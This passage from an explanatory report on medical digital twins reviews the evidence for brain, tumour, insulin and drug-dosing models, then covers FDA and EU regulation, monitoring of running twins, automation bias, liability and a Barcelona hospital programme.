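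3. Every region gets the same set of equations, the Epileptor, which can produce seizure-like activity. One parameter, the region's excitability, helps determine whether it stays at rest or starts to seize.
4. Doctors have already placed thin electrodes deep in the brain to record seizures. A CT scan shows where the electrodes are, so the model can calculate what each would pick up.
5. The software adjusts the excitability of the regions and the overall strength of the connections until the simulated recordings resemble the real ones. Each region then gets a score, and the software flags those above 0.5.

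The Johns Hopkins heart model had no parameters fitted to the patient, whereas the VEP fits the excitability of brain regions to the patient's seizures and takes the anatomy and connections from the patient's scans. Only the equations and the rules for dividing up the brain come from elsewhere. The connections matter because a region may seize only when neighbouring regions trigger it. In one woman, the model identified two of three regions only when it included her nerve connections.

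The VEP models the whole brain, so it can flag a region that has no electrode. But recording from only part of the brain creates an identifiability problem, because different patterns of hidden activity can produce similar recordings. In the same woman, the posterior distributions for four regions that seized later had several separate peaks as a result. To see how much a result depends on the electrodes, the researchers refit the model 100 times, each time leaving out a randomly chosen sensor.

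They also tested the method on a simulated patient whose seizures started in three known regions, and it found all three. They simulated the patient with a much more detailed model than the one they fitted, which makes the test harder than usual. But both models used versions of the Epileptor equations, so the test can't show whether those equations describe a real seizure well enough.

### Agreement with the clinicians

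Wang, Woodman and colleagues then applied the VEP to 53 past patients and compared its results with the zones that clinicians had identified. On average, 61% of the regions it flagged were in the clinicians' zone (precision 0.61), and it found 48% of the regions in that zone (recall 0.48).

Those figures are hard to interpret because the zone clinicians choose isn't necessarily the right one. Suppose clinicians find the right zone in 60 of 100 patients. A perfect model would agree with them in only those 60, while a model that copied them would agree in all 100 and be useless. Low agreement might therefore mean that the model is either worse or better than the clinicians.

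The model's results and the clinicians' judgements aren't independent either. In *Virtual epileptic patient brain modeling* (2022), Makhalova, Medina Villalon and colleagues studied what seems to be the same group of patients and found similar agreement. Their clinicians partly relied on an index of how early and how strongly fast electrical activity appears at each electrode. The VEP's prior also uses the timing and frequency of activity in the same recordings, so some agreement would be likely even if the simulated brain contributed nothing.

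### What happened after surgery

Surgical results are a better test. Wang, Woodman and colleagues calculated what share of the flagged regions surgeons had left in place in 25 patients. The share averaged 3% in the 12 patients whose seizures stopped and 41% in the 13 whose seizures continued.

We'd expect this if the flagged regions cause seizures, but the size of the operation could also explain it. A large operation will remove most flagged regions wherever they are, and it may also be more likely to stop the seizures. In one patient who became seizure-free, the surgeons removed 19 regions, although the clinicians had identified only seven as the source. The researchers acknowledge that large operations contributed to the low figure.

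Makhalova and colleagues came closer to answering the important question of whether the VEP detects anything the clinicians miss. Of the 198 regions it flagged across all 53 patients, 84 were outside the clinicians' zone, and 25 of those had no electrode in them. Among the 28 patients with surgical results, those who still had seizures had an average of 1.64 such regions left in place, compared with 0.07 in those who became seizure-free.

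That is the most promising result for the VEP so far, but the patients whose surgery failed may have had more widespread epilepsy. The model also flagged more extra regions overall in these patients, and widespread epilepsy would both give it more to flag and make surgery less likely to work. Makhalova's team adds that some of these regions may help seizures spread without starting them. Neither study can show that removing the extra regions would have helped.

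A 29-year-old woman's seizures returned soon after surgeons removed the two brain regions her doctors had identified. The VEP had flagged a third. Physics World's *Virtual brain helps improve the outcome of epilepsy surgery* reports that surgeons later removed it, and that she had been free of seizures for the five months since. However, Makhalova and colleagues describe what appears to be the same woman, and the second operation they planned also included two other areas, where a magnetic recording of her brain had found abnormal activity. Her recovery may therefore have had little to do with the region the VEP flagged.

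The model may also miss regions that need to be removed. Eleven patients became seizure-free after surgeons removed every region the model had flagged. In four of them, the surgeons had also removed regions that the clinicians had identified and the model had not, all of which contained a lesion visible on MRI. The model may have failed to detect these regions, or they may have been harmless and the surgeons could have spared them. Past operations can't settle this, because nobody knows whether the four patients would have become seizure-free after a smaller one.

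### The EPINOV trial

EPINOV, a French randomised trial, should show whether using the VEP improves results. The trial involves 356 patients at 11 centres, according to Physics World. The ClinicalTrials.Veeva entry, *Improving EPilepsy Surgery Management and progNOsis Using Virtual Epileptic Patient Software (VEP)*, lists an age range of 12 to 65 and an open-label design, so patients and doctors know who is in which group.

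The Institut de Neurosciences des Systèmes' *EPINOV “Improving EPIlepsy surgery management and progNOsis using Virtual brain technology”* explains the design. Doctors in one group receive a VEP report before they meet to plan surgery, while those in the other plan without it. The researchers will compare seizures after one year, and examine complications and how far the reports changed the surgical plans. They will run the model afterwards for control patients who had surgery, to see whether it would have flagged regions that the surgeons left behind.

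The full results of EPINOV had not appeared by early December 2026. The team presented first insights at a public meeting in December 2025, but EBRAINS's *EPINOV Clinical Trial* describes only two cases and doesn't compare the groups. EBRAINS expected the evaluation phase to end in late 2026, with more analysis to follow. In September 2026, Zhao, Wang and colleagues still described the VEP as largely investigational in *Multimodal neuroimaging fusion in presurgical evaluation of drug-resistant epilepsy*. They warned that greater confidence about the zone's location doesn't automatically mean fewer seizures.

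EPINOV may be too small to detect a modest benefit. If all 356 patients had surgery and half of the control group became seizure-free, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 50% to about 65%. But not everyone who has electrodes implanted goes on to surgery, and in the earlier group of 53, only 28 did. At that rate, the trial could reliably detect only an increase to about 70%. If VEP reports influence who has surgery, the patients operated on in the two groups would no longer be comparable, and the analysis would need to account for that.

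Under the strict definition, the VEP is a personalised digital model, since doctors build it once to plan one operation. The same team is working on a more detailed version that also simulates electrical stimulation of the brain. In *Virtual brain twins for stimulation in epilepsy*, Wang, Dollomaja and colleagues (2025) demonstrated it with one patient's anatomy and simulated seizures. The fitting method found the region where they had set the seizures to start, which is a check of the software and not clinical evidence.

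### Tumour models fitted to repeated scans

In cancer, developers can fit a model to the change between scans. A simple one is

dN/dt = kN(1 − N/K) − cN

where N is the number of tumour cells, k is how fast they multiply, K is the largest number the tissue can support, and c is how fast the treatment kills them. More detailed versions apply this equation to every point in the scan and add a term for cells moving into neighbouring tissue.

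In an invented example, a tumour shrinks from 10 to 6 cubic centimetres during the first six weeks of chemotherapy. If the tumour is far below the size limit, the model predicts that it will shrink by the same proportion in the next six weeks, to 3.6 cubic centimetres. But the two scans determine only the difference between k and c, so the forecast may be accurate if the same treatment continues but useless for deciding whether to stop it, as with the prostate tumours in the section on identifiability.

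Wu, Jarrett and colleagues (2022) tested a detailed model of this kind in *MRI-Based Digital Models Forecast Patient-Specific Treatment Responses to Neoadjuvant Chemotherapy in Triple-Negative Breast Cancer*. They studied 56 women who had chemotherapy before surgery. They fitted the model to MRI scans taken before treatment and after two cycles, then used it to predict the state of each tumour after four cycles. The predicted and measured changes in tumour volume had a concordance of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement.

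They then added the scan taken after four cycles and predicted whether any cancer would remain at the end of chemotherapy. The model's AUC was 0.89, compared with 0.78 for tumour volume alone. This comparison makes the study stronger than most, because a doctor could use volume without a model. Both methods identified only 72% of the women whose cancer had gone completely, but the model wrongly predicted a complete response in fewer of the others. The forecasts covered only the treatment the women received and didn't influence it.

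There is much less evidence that a tumour model can improve treatment. In *Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone*, Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2022) report a small trial of adaptive therapy for advanced prostate cancer. Seventeen men paused and restarted abiraterone according to their PSA, on the schedule described in the section on identifiability. Their cancer took a median of 33.5 months to progress, compared with 14.3 months in 16 men on standard dosing. The men on the adaptive schedule spent an average of 46% of their time off the drug.

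The difference is large, but the study was not randomised. The men in the comparison group had been eligible but had chosen standard treatment, so they may have differed in other ways. The researchers also used a model of competing tumour cells to devise a single rule, which they applied to everyone, rather than fitting a model to each man to set his treatment.

Some studies evaluate a model's treatment recommendations using the model's own predictions. *Optimal Treatment Selection in Sequential Systemic and Locoregional Therapy of Oropharyngeal Squamous Carcinomas* (Tardini, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a twin built to choose a sequence of treatments for throat cancer. For 134 patients, the twin predicted that its choices would raise survival by 3.7 percentage points compared with the doctors' choices, with an interval from 0.8 points worse to 9.0 points better. The interval includes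 zero, and even if it did not, the result would show a gain only in simulation.

### Insulin in intensive care

Intensive care suits frequently updated models. Severe illness, steroids and tube feeding can change how a patient responds to insulin within hours, and nurses already measure glucose regularly. After each measurement, software can re-estimate the patient's insulin sensitivity, predict glucose at several insulin infusion rates and recommend one. The nurse sets the pump, and the next measurement shows how accurate the prediction was. Such a system is a digital twin in the strict sense, although systems like this were in use before medicine adopted the term.

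Plank, Blaha and colleagues (2006) compared such a system with the usual protocols in 60 patients after heart surgery, in *Multicentric, Randomized, Controlled Trial to Evaluate Blood Glucose Control by the Model Predictive Control Algorithm*. Over the first 24 hours, glucose was within the target range of about 80 to 110 mg/dL for 52% of the time with the model and 19% with the usual protocols. The trial was too small and short to show whether this improved the patients' health.

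In an early randomised trial of 300 patients, software called LOGIC-Insulin kept blood glucose closer to the target than nurses did. A later, much larger trial suggests that tight glucose control itself has little benefit. In *Tight Blood-Glucose Control without Early Parenteral Nutrition in the ICU* (2023), Gunst, Debaveye and colleagues randomly assigned 9,230 patients to tight or relaxed control, with LOGIC-Insulin advising on doses in the tight group.

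The software also controlled glucose in the large trial, with a median morning level of 107 mg/dL in the tight group and 140 in the relaxed group. But patients in the tight group didn't leave intensive care any sooner, and 10.5% of them died within 90 days, compared with 10.1% in the relaxed group. Kidney and liver problems appeared to be less common with tight control, but these were secondary results.

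The trial compared two targets, not two ways of reaching the same target, so it doesn't show that the software was useless. A hospital that wants a moderate target could still use a model to reach it safely. But a twin that controls a measurement doesn't necessarily improve health.

### Doses set from measured drug levels

Hospitals have adjusted doses to measured drug levels for decades. Many combine a blood test with population data, as in the infusion example. Pharmacologists call this model-informed precision dosing. It has more evidence from randomised trials than most things called digital twins, but the results are mixed.

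In *Improved Tacrolimus Target Concentration Achievement Using Computerized Dosing in Renal Transplant Recipients*, Størset, Åsberg and colleagues (2015) tested whether a computer model keeps drug levels in the target range more often than doctors do. Tacrolimus helps prevent rejection of a transplanted kidney, but too much can damage the kidney. The researchers randomly assigned 80 patients to doses chosen by the model or by experienced transplant doctors. Among patients at standard risk of rejection, a median of 90% of drug levels were in the target range with the model and 78% with the doctors. Both groups had regular blood tests, so the trial isolates the model's contribution unusually well. It was too small to show whether the model reduced rejection.

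The best evidence of better health comes from childhood leukaemia. In *Conventional Compared with Individualized Chemotherapy for Childhood Acute Lymphoblastic Leukemia*, Evans, Relling and colleagues (1998) randomly assigned 182 children to standard doses or to doses based on how fast each child cleared the drugs. Among children with the more common B-cell type, 76% were still in their first remission after five years on individual doses, compared with 66% on standard doses. Individual doses did not improve results for children with the T-cell type.

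Strik, Löwenberg and colleagues (2021) also found a benefit, in *Efficacy of dashboard driven dosing of infliximab in inflammatory bowel disease patients*. In their trial of 80 people, 88% of those given model-guided doses stayed in remission for a year, compared with 64% of those who continued their usual treatment. But only the model-guided group had its doses adjusted to measured drug levels, so a simple rule for raising or lowering the dose might have worked just as well as the model.

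*Open-label, randomized study of individualized, pharmacokinetically (PK)-guided dosing of paclitaxel* (Joerger, von Pawel and colleagues, 2016) compared model-guided and standard doses of the cancer drug in 365 randomly assigned people with lung cancer. The trial missed its main goal of reducing dangerously low neutrophil counts, which occurred in 16% of people given model-guided doses and 19% of those given standard doses. Moderate or severe nerve damage was less common with model-guided doses (23% versus 38%), and survival was similar. However, the model-guided doses tended to be lower, so giving everyone less of the drug might have had much the same effect.

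The antibiotic results are the most discouraging. In *Model-informed precision dosing of beta-lactam antibiotics and ciprofloxacin in critically ill patients*, Ewoldt, Abdulla and colleagues (2022) studied 388 people in intensive care. The median stay was ten days with model-guided doses and eight with standard doses. After adjustment, the results were compatible with model-guided stays from 4% shorter to 41% longer.

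However, about 60% of patients in each group had drug levels on target by the third day, so the model hadn't improved drug levels. The trial therefore provides little evidence on whether reaching the target would help. It does show that software can predict drug levels well and still make no difference on a ward, where the advice has to arrive early and clinicians have to follow it.

### Does dosing software count as a twin?

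Jarab and colleagues argue that dosing software is only a building block for a twin, because it usually deals with one drug and updates only at set times. They expect a twin to also link the response to the drug with the course of the disease, organ function, other medicines and health outcomes. This would be useful in intensive care, where a patient may be on a dozen drugs and the best dose of one can depend on the others.

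The dosing software is arguably a twin, because even a narrow model can meet every part of the strict definition. It represents how one patient handles a drug, updates with each blood test and predicts the effect of different doses. A clinician acts on its advice, and the next blood test feeds the result back into the model. The National Academies' definition doesn't require more drugs or more kinds of data. Jarab's team accepts that a twin may represent a single biological system, and that the line between advanced dosing software and early twins is blurred.

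The second argument is stronger, at least for patients whose doses change repeatedly. A model that calculates a single dose is only a personalised model. If models used for repeated dosing count as digital twins, twins have been tested in randomised trials since at least the 1990s, with some clear benefits and some failures. Reviews that search for "digital twin" will miss nearly all of those trials.

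### The evidence across medicine

One such review, published in 2024, found only 12 studies that measured the effect of digital twins on health. Just one was a randomised trial, which followed 319 people with type 2 diabetes for a year. The review reported an overall effectiveness of 80%, meaning that 36 of the 45 outcomes it counted were favourable.

That percentage means very little. Five of the 12 studies measured benefits in virtual patients, so their outcomes were predictions. Three others tested whether a twin could predict or measure something, and the review counted a successful prediction as an effective outcome. One of these estimated that brain shrinkage in multiple sclerosis begins five or six years before symptoms, which could be useful to know but did not improve any patient's health.

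Reviews from 2026 are more cautious. Nawabi, Eminovic and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of Digital Twins in Stroke Care*, found eight studies up to April 2025, and none of the models was in routine use. Four predicted stroke risk, two simulated clot removal, one detected blocked arteries and one forecast what happens after a stroke.

The most convincing of the eight calculated the speed of blood through narrowed neck arteries in 32 patients, and its results were within about 9% of ultrasound measurements on average. Another generated patient records that a computer couldn't distinguish from real ones, which shows that the records were realistic, but not that they were correct for any particular patient. A third predicted strokes with 98.3% accuracy in a public dataset, but accuracy is a poor measure for uncommon events. If one person in 20 has a stroke, predicting that nobody will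 is already 95% accurate.

In *Digital Twins in Orthopedics and Trauma*, Glinkowski, Gieroba and Śliwczyński (2026) found that most twins were one-off simulations of a patient's bones or joints. The only randomised trial tested a tool that helps people decide whether to have a knee replaced. The tool improved the quality of their decisions compared with education alone, which is useful but doesn't show that it reduced pain or improved movement. Glinkowski and colleagues note that the tools with the best evidence are fairly simple, and that the most sophisticated models are often the furthest from clinical use.

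The table sorts the main studies in these fields by the kind of evidence they provide. A dash means none of the studies described here provides that kind.

| Field | Agreement with past data | Prediction of later results | Feasibility in care | Randomised outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy surgery | Partial agreement with clinicians in 53 patients | — | Doctors receive reports in EPINOV | EPINOV results awaited |
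| Tumour growth | — | Later scans predicted from earlier ones in 56 women | Model-inspired rule used in 17 men | — |
| Insulin in intensive care | — | Updated predictions used at the bedside | Yes | Better glucose control, but no shorter stay from a tighter target |
| Drug dosing | — | Later drug levels predicted from earlier ones | Long in use | Benefits in leukaemia and bowel disease, no shorter stay with antibiotics |
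| Stroke | Blood speed close to ultrasound in 32 patients | — | — | — |
| Orthopaedics | Mostly simulations and accuracy studies | — | A few pilot uses | Better decisions about knee replacement |

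## Approving a twin and monitoring it in use

Software that helps to diagnose or treat a patient is usually a medical device. Even if a twin does well in a trial, a regulator or an officially designated inspector usually has to assess it before a company can sell it. They assess one version of the software for one stated purpose, but a twin keeps changing with its patient, so much of the safety work begins after approval.

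### When software is a device in the United States

American law exempts some decision software from the rules for devices. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions for exemption, all of which the software has to meet:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from sensors and similar equipment.
2. It works from ordinary medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single laboratory result.
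3. It offers recommendations to a health professional and doesn't direct the treatment.
4. The professional can review the basis of each recommendation, and so needn't rely mainly on the software.

Most twins fail the first condition. Heart models start from a scan, and FDA lists software that calculates fractional flow reserve from CT images as an example of a device. FDA also counts the readings from a continuous glucose sensor as a pattern. Software can be a device even when a clinician reviews its output, as with software that drafts a radiotherapy plan from scans. Software that advises patients directly is a device too, and FDA's example is a program that helps people with diabetes calculate insulin doses. However, FDA doesn't enforce the rules for some low-risk products.

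Dosing software is harder to classify. According to FDA, software that suggests several options for intravenous fluids from a patient's daily blood tests can be exempt, but software that looks for deterioration in hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings is a device. The frequent updating that helps to make a model a twin therefore also tends to make it a device. The infusion twin might meet the first condition with one blood test a day but fail it with one an hour. It could also fail the third condition because it recommends only one infusion rate.

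FDA's 29 January guidance still refers companies to a 2017 document on the clinical evaluation of software. FDA had withdrawn that document on 7 January, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026), so companies now have less advice from FDA on what clinical evidence to collect.

### Routes to the American market

A company can use a 510(k) submission, which often requires no new clinical trial, if its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If nothing comparable exists and the risk is low or moderate, the company can request a De Novo classification. This creates a new category of device, which companies can cite in 510(k) submissions for later products. High-risk devices need premarket approval, usually with clinical trials. The evidence about the model itself follows the FDA credibility guidance described earlier.

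Researchers may need to try a twin on patients before it is authorised. If the study poses a significant risk, as it does when doctors burn heart tissue at a model's targets, FDA must first grant an investigational device exemption, and an ethics board must also approve the study. FDA can limit the number of patients and hospitals, and it restricted the TWIN-VT trial to ten people at one hospital. An exemption permits the study but is not evidence that the device works.

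Once a device is authorised, the company normally needs to make a new submission to FDA for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has let FDA approve some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. For AI devices, FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

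A plan for a glucose twin might let the company retrain the twin's neural network every six months. The company would test each new version on the records of 500 people whose data it had never used for training, and release that version only if errors didn't rise in any age group and warnings of low glucose stayed as reliable as before. A plan generally can't cover a new purpose, such as moving from advising on insulin to delivering insulin.

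If the FDA has authorised the procedure for fitting a twin to its patient, the new parameter values from each refit are outputs of the product, so refitting is arguably not a change to the device.

### What three authorised products may claim

FDA has authorised several products that make predictions for individual patients. The table gives the purpose in each product's original authorisation.

| Product | Route and year | Authorised purpose |
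|---|---|---|
| HeartFlow FFR-CT | De Novo, 2014 | Calculate fractional flow reserve from an existing CT scan, to help clinicians assess the arteries of stable patients with symptoms of coronary disease |
| FEops HEARTguide | De Novo, 2019 | Predict how the frame of an artificial aortic valve will deform in a patient's heart, to help clinicians evaluate its size and position |
| Control-IQ | De Novo, 2019 | Adjust background insulin and give correction doses from sensor readings and predicted glucose, in people aged 14 or over with type 1 diabetes |

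None of these purposes includes extending life or preventing heart attacks. For HeartFlow, the FDA reviewed a comparison with pressure-wire measurements. The software correctly identified 84% of the significant blockages and 86% of those that were not significant. That comparison supports only the claim about the pressure ratio.

The first two products build a model once and leave the decision to a clinician. Control-IQ comes closer to a strict twin because it acts on its predictions and receives the results through the sensor. But it relies partly on settings the user enters, so whether it counts as one depends on how much fitting the definition requires. FDA authorised none of them as a "digital twin", which is a marketing term, not a regulatory category.

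### European law

In the European Union, a device needs a CE mark under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017. Software that informs treatment is in class IIa or higher, and it is in class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. A twin used to choose where to burn heart tissue would probably be in class III. An independent organisation called a notified body has to assess any product in class IIa or higher.

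The AI Act adds duties. AI in a device counts as high-risk if the device rules require an outside assessment, which they do for most medical AI, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The manufacturer must then manage the quality of its data, keep logs, provide for human oversight, and show that the system is accurate, robust and secure. The Act may not cover a purely mechanistic twin, because it applies only to systems that infer how to produce their outputs. It probably covers hybrid and learned twins.

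These duties don't apply to medical devices yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026, moving the start date for AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The law firm Cooley says a model already on sale by then is exempt until its design changes significantly. That exemption may not last long for a twin that its developer retrains regularly. However, the Act allows a manufacturer to set out future changes to a learning system at its first assessment, much like an American change control plan.

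MedTech Europe, the medical device industry's trade association, sought a single set of requirements under the device rules but didn't get it, according to its *AI Act deal lands* (2026). However, the Commission can now limit AI Act duties that duplicate equally protective device rules, and a separate proposal from December 2025 would make the device rules the main framework. A developer starting now therefore can't be sure which duties will apply in 2028.

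Finding an assessor may also be difficult. Under the European Union amendment, notified bodies for devices can assess high-risk AI, on certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. After that, these bodies need a separate designation, and the duties begin about six months later.

### A displaced glucose sensor

An invented example shows how a twin that passed every test can still go wrong. A twin recommends a woman's background insulin rate for the night, when she isn't eating, using a very simple model:

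glucose = 120 / (S × R)

R is the insulin rate in units per hour, and S is her insulin sensitivity compared with its usual value. When both are 1, her glucose is at its target of 120 mg/dL. On Monday evening she catches the sensor on a door frame, and from then on it reads 40% too low.

| | True glucose | Sensor reading | Fitted sensitivity | Insulin rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday night | 120 | 120 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
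| Monday night | 120 | 72 | 1.67 | 1.0 |
| Tuesday night | 200 | 120 | 1.67 | 0.6 |

On Monday night the twin predicts a glucose of 120, but the sensor reads 72. The model has no term for a faulty sensor, so the fitting step attributes the gap to the patient and raises her estimated insulin sensitivity to 120/72 = 1.67. The twin then recommends cutting the insulin rate to 0.6. Her true glucose rises to 200, but the sensor reports 120, which matches the twin's prediction.

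From then on the predictions look perfect. An alarm set to sound after three misses in five predictions would never go off, because only one miss occurred before the refit hid the fault. The woman's glucose is 200 mg/dL every night, and she gets so little background insulin that an illness could bring on ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. A sensor that read 80% too high would do harm faster, because the twin would raise the insulin rate to 1.8 and her glucose would fall to 67 mg/dL.

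Real sensors have failed in this way. In November 2025, Abbott warned that some of its glucose sensors read too low. It reported 736 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault.

The software has to check for the error before the refit. Suppose the woman's fitted sensitivity normally varies from night to night with a standard deviation of 0.15 on the log scale. A jump from 1 to 1.67 is a change of 0.51 on that scale, more than three standard deviations. The software should therefore keep the old value and prompt her to do a finger-prick test at once, since a true reading of 72 would be close to dangerous. Her meter shows 120, so she replaces the sensor, and the software discards every reading since the fault began. If the meter had also shown about 72, the change would have been real and the refit could have gone ahead.

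This check would miss a slow fault. A sensor that lost 5% of its reading each day would never cause a suspicious jump, but after ten days it would also read 40% too low. To catch this, the software has to compare the fitted value with the last one confirmed by a finger-prick test, and request a new test every few days.

### Other checks on a running twin

Many faults in the data are simple. A glucose of 120 mg/dL is 6.7 mmol/L, the unit used in many countries, so a program that confuses the two units will treat a normal reading as life-threatening. Before results reach the model, software can reject any that have impossible times or come from another patient's record.

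Someone has to respond to each alarm, so a ward can handle only a limited number. A ward with 20 patients and hourly predictions for each produces 96 separate sets of five predictions a day. The rule of three misses in five would then raise nearly one false alarm a day even if every twin were perfect. Staff might accept that rate, but they probably wouldn't accept a false alarm every hour.

A refitted model should also be tested before it replaces the old one. The software can run both versions on the next few measurements, adopt the new one only if it predicts them better, and keep the old one in case it has to switch back. In intensive care, this comparison has to be short because patients change within hours.

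A twin needs a fallback for when it can't give reliable advice. Automated insulin systems generally return to the user's preset background rate when sensor data stop, and a ward can go back to its usual dosing protocol. The screen has to make the switch obvious, and staff need enough practice with the protocol to use it safely.

The hospital should log each recommendation, the data and software version that produced it, the clinician's response, and the patient's outcome. American manufacturers generally have 30 days to report a death or serious injury that their device may have caused, but nobody will suspect that the twin contributed unless its advice was recorded. Comparing outcomes in the log won't establish whether following the advice helps, because clinicians may reject it mostly in difficult cases.

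The hospital should also report accuracy separately for groups that were scarce in the source data, such as women in the older piperacillin studies, because the overall rate can be right while the rate for a small group is too low. Suppose a twin makes 1,000 predictions with 90% intervals, and 900 outcomes fall inside them. If 60 of the predictions were for women and only 45 of their outcomes fell inside, the intervals captured 75% of outcomes for women and 91% for men. If the predictions are independent, a rate that low would almost never occur by chance with intervals that were accurate for women.

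### Too much trust and too little

The FDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated suggestion. A clinician may follow wrong advice, or fail to act because no advice appeared, and both errors are more likely when time is short.

Little research has examined whether doctors rely too much on twins' predictions, but a study of breast scans suggests how large the problem could be. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to 46%. Radiologists can check a suggestion against the scan, but a doctor has no comparable way to check a twin's prediction about a dose nobody has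 given.

Clinicians also often ignore advice. *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry*, a review by van der Sijs and colleagues (2006), found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. Many of those alerts were irrelevant, so overriding them was often sensible, but clinicians can also override important alerts out of habit.

If clinicians record their own plan before they see the twin's, the hospital can spot those who always follow the twin and so aren't providing the oversight that the approval assumed. It can also spot those who never follow it, whose patients get no benefit from the twin.

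### Who answers for harm

If the woman with the displaced sensor ended up in hospital, she might have a claim against the sensor's manufacturer, the twin's developer for refitting without a check, or a clinic that approved a 40% cut in insulin without asking for a finger-prick. In the United States, malpractice law covers the clinic and product liability law covers the two companies. The Supreme Court held in 2008 that a device's premarket approval blocks many claims against the manufacturer under state law. A 510(k) clearance generally doesn't block those claims.

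Doctors may worry that following a computer's unusual advice will expose them to a lawsuit. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) had 2,000 American adults judge a doctor whose patient was harmed after an AI recommended a drug dose. Accepting advice to give standard care protected the doctor, but rejecting advice to give non-standard care brought no similar protection. The researchers concluded that liability law is unlikely to discourage the use of such tools. However, participants read a short written case, whereas a real jury would hear from experts on both sides.

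Participants at a 2023 meeting on medical twins wanted liability clarified, among other matters (Stahlberg, Kleese Van Dam and colleagues, 2024, *The First Virtual Human Global Summit*). The European Union has since answered part of the question with new product liability rules, which treat software as a product and apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer can be liable for a fault that arises from a later update under its control, and a court can presume a defect if the technology makes one excessively hard to prove.

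### What patients should know

People in a trial have to give informed consent, but the rules for routine care are less clear. The AI Act requires organisations to tell people when certain high-risk systems help make decisions about them. This requirement applies to listed uses, such as hiring and emergency triage, and not to medical devices in general.

Patients should still learn what the model predicts, how often it is wrong for people like them, who makes the final decision, and what their care would be without it. They should also learn how much of the model is based on their own data. In the Johns Hopkins heart model, only the heart's shape and scars come from the patient.

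The word "twin" makes this harder to explain. In Catalan News' *Barcelona hospital to create virtual patient replicas to predict disease progression* (2026), Isidre Barrachina, a 63-year-old with an irregular heartbeat, described the technology as a way to "run tests on my heart without it actually being my heart". This describes the aim fairly, but a patient could easily take it to mean that the model matches the heart in every way that matters.

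### The Vall d'Hebron programme

Barrachina hopes to benefit from a programme that Vall d'Hebron, a large public hospital in Barcelona, announced in November 2026. The programme has €11.7 million from the European Regional Development Fund to build models of patients' organs from scans, clinical records and genetic data. According to Xinhua's *Spanish hospital to develop human digital twins to predict disease progression* (2026), the hospital's specialists and technology companies will develop the models over the next three years. The planned uses include heart disease, congenital conditions and migraine.

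Manel Escobar, who heads diagnostic radiology at the hospital, told Xinhua that the team can simulate which treatment would work best for a person. He seems to be describing the goal, because Catalan News reports that the hospital doesn't expect its first models to be ready for clinical validation until the end of 2029. The headline of Redacción Médica's *Vall d'Hebron sitúa a España a la vanguardia europea* (2026) also puts the start of multicentre trials about three years away.

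Catalan News calls the project the first of its kind in Europe. It may be unusual in covering so many specialties at one hospital, but French researchers are already running a randomised trial of brain models at 11 centres. The breadth is also a risk, because no equations for migraine are as well tested as those for the heart, which draw on decades of physiology.

On this timetable, the AI Act's duties for medical devices should already apply when the models are ready, so the hospital and its partners need to plan for them from the start. Under certain conditions, European law lets a hospital make and use its own devices without a CE mark, but not transfer them to another institution. The multicentre trials would need authorisation as clinical investigations, and sales to other hospitals would need the full assessment. If the trials begin on schedule and follow patients for a year, their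 results are unlikely before 2031.
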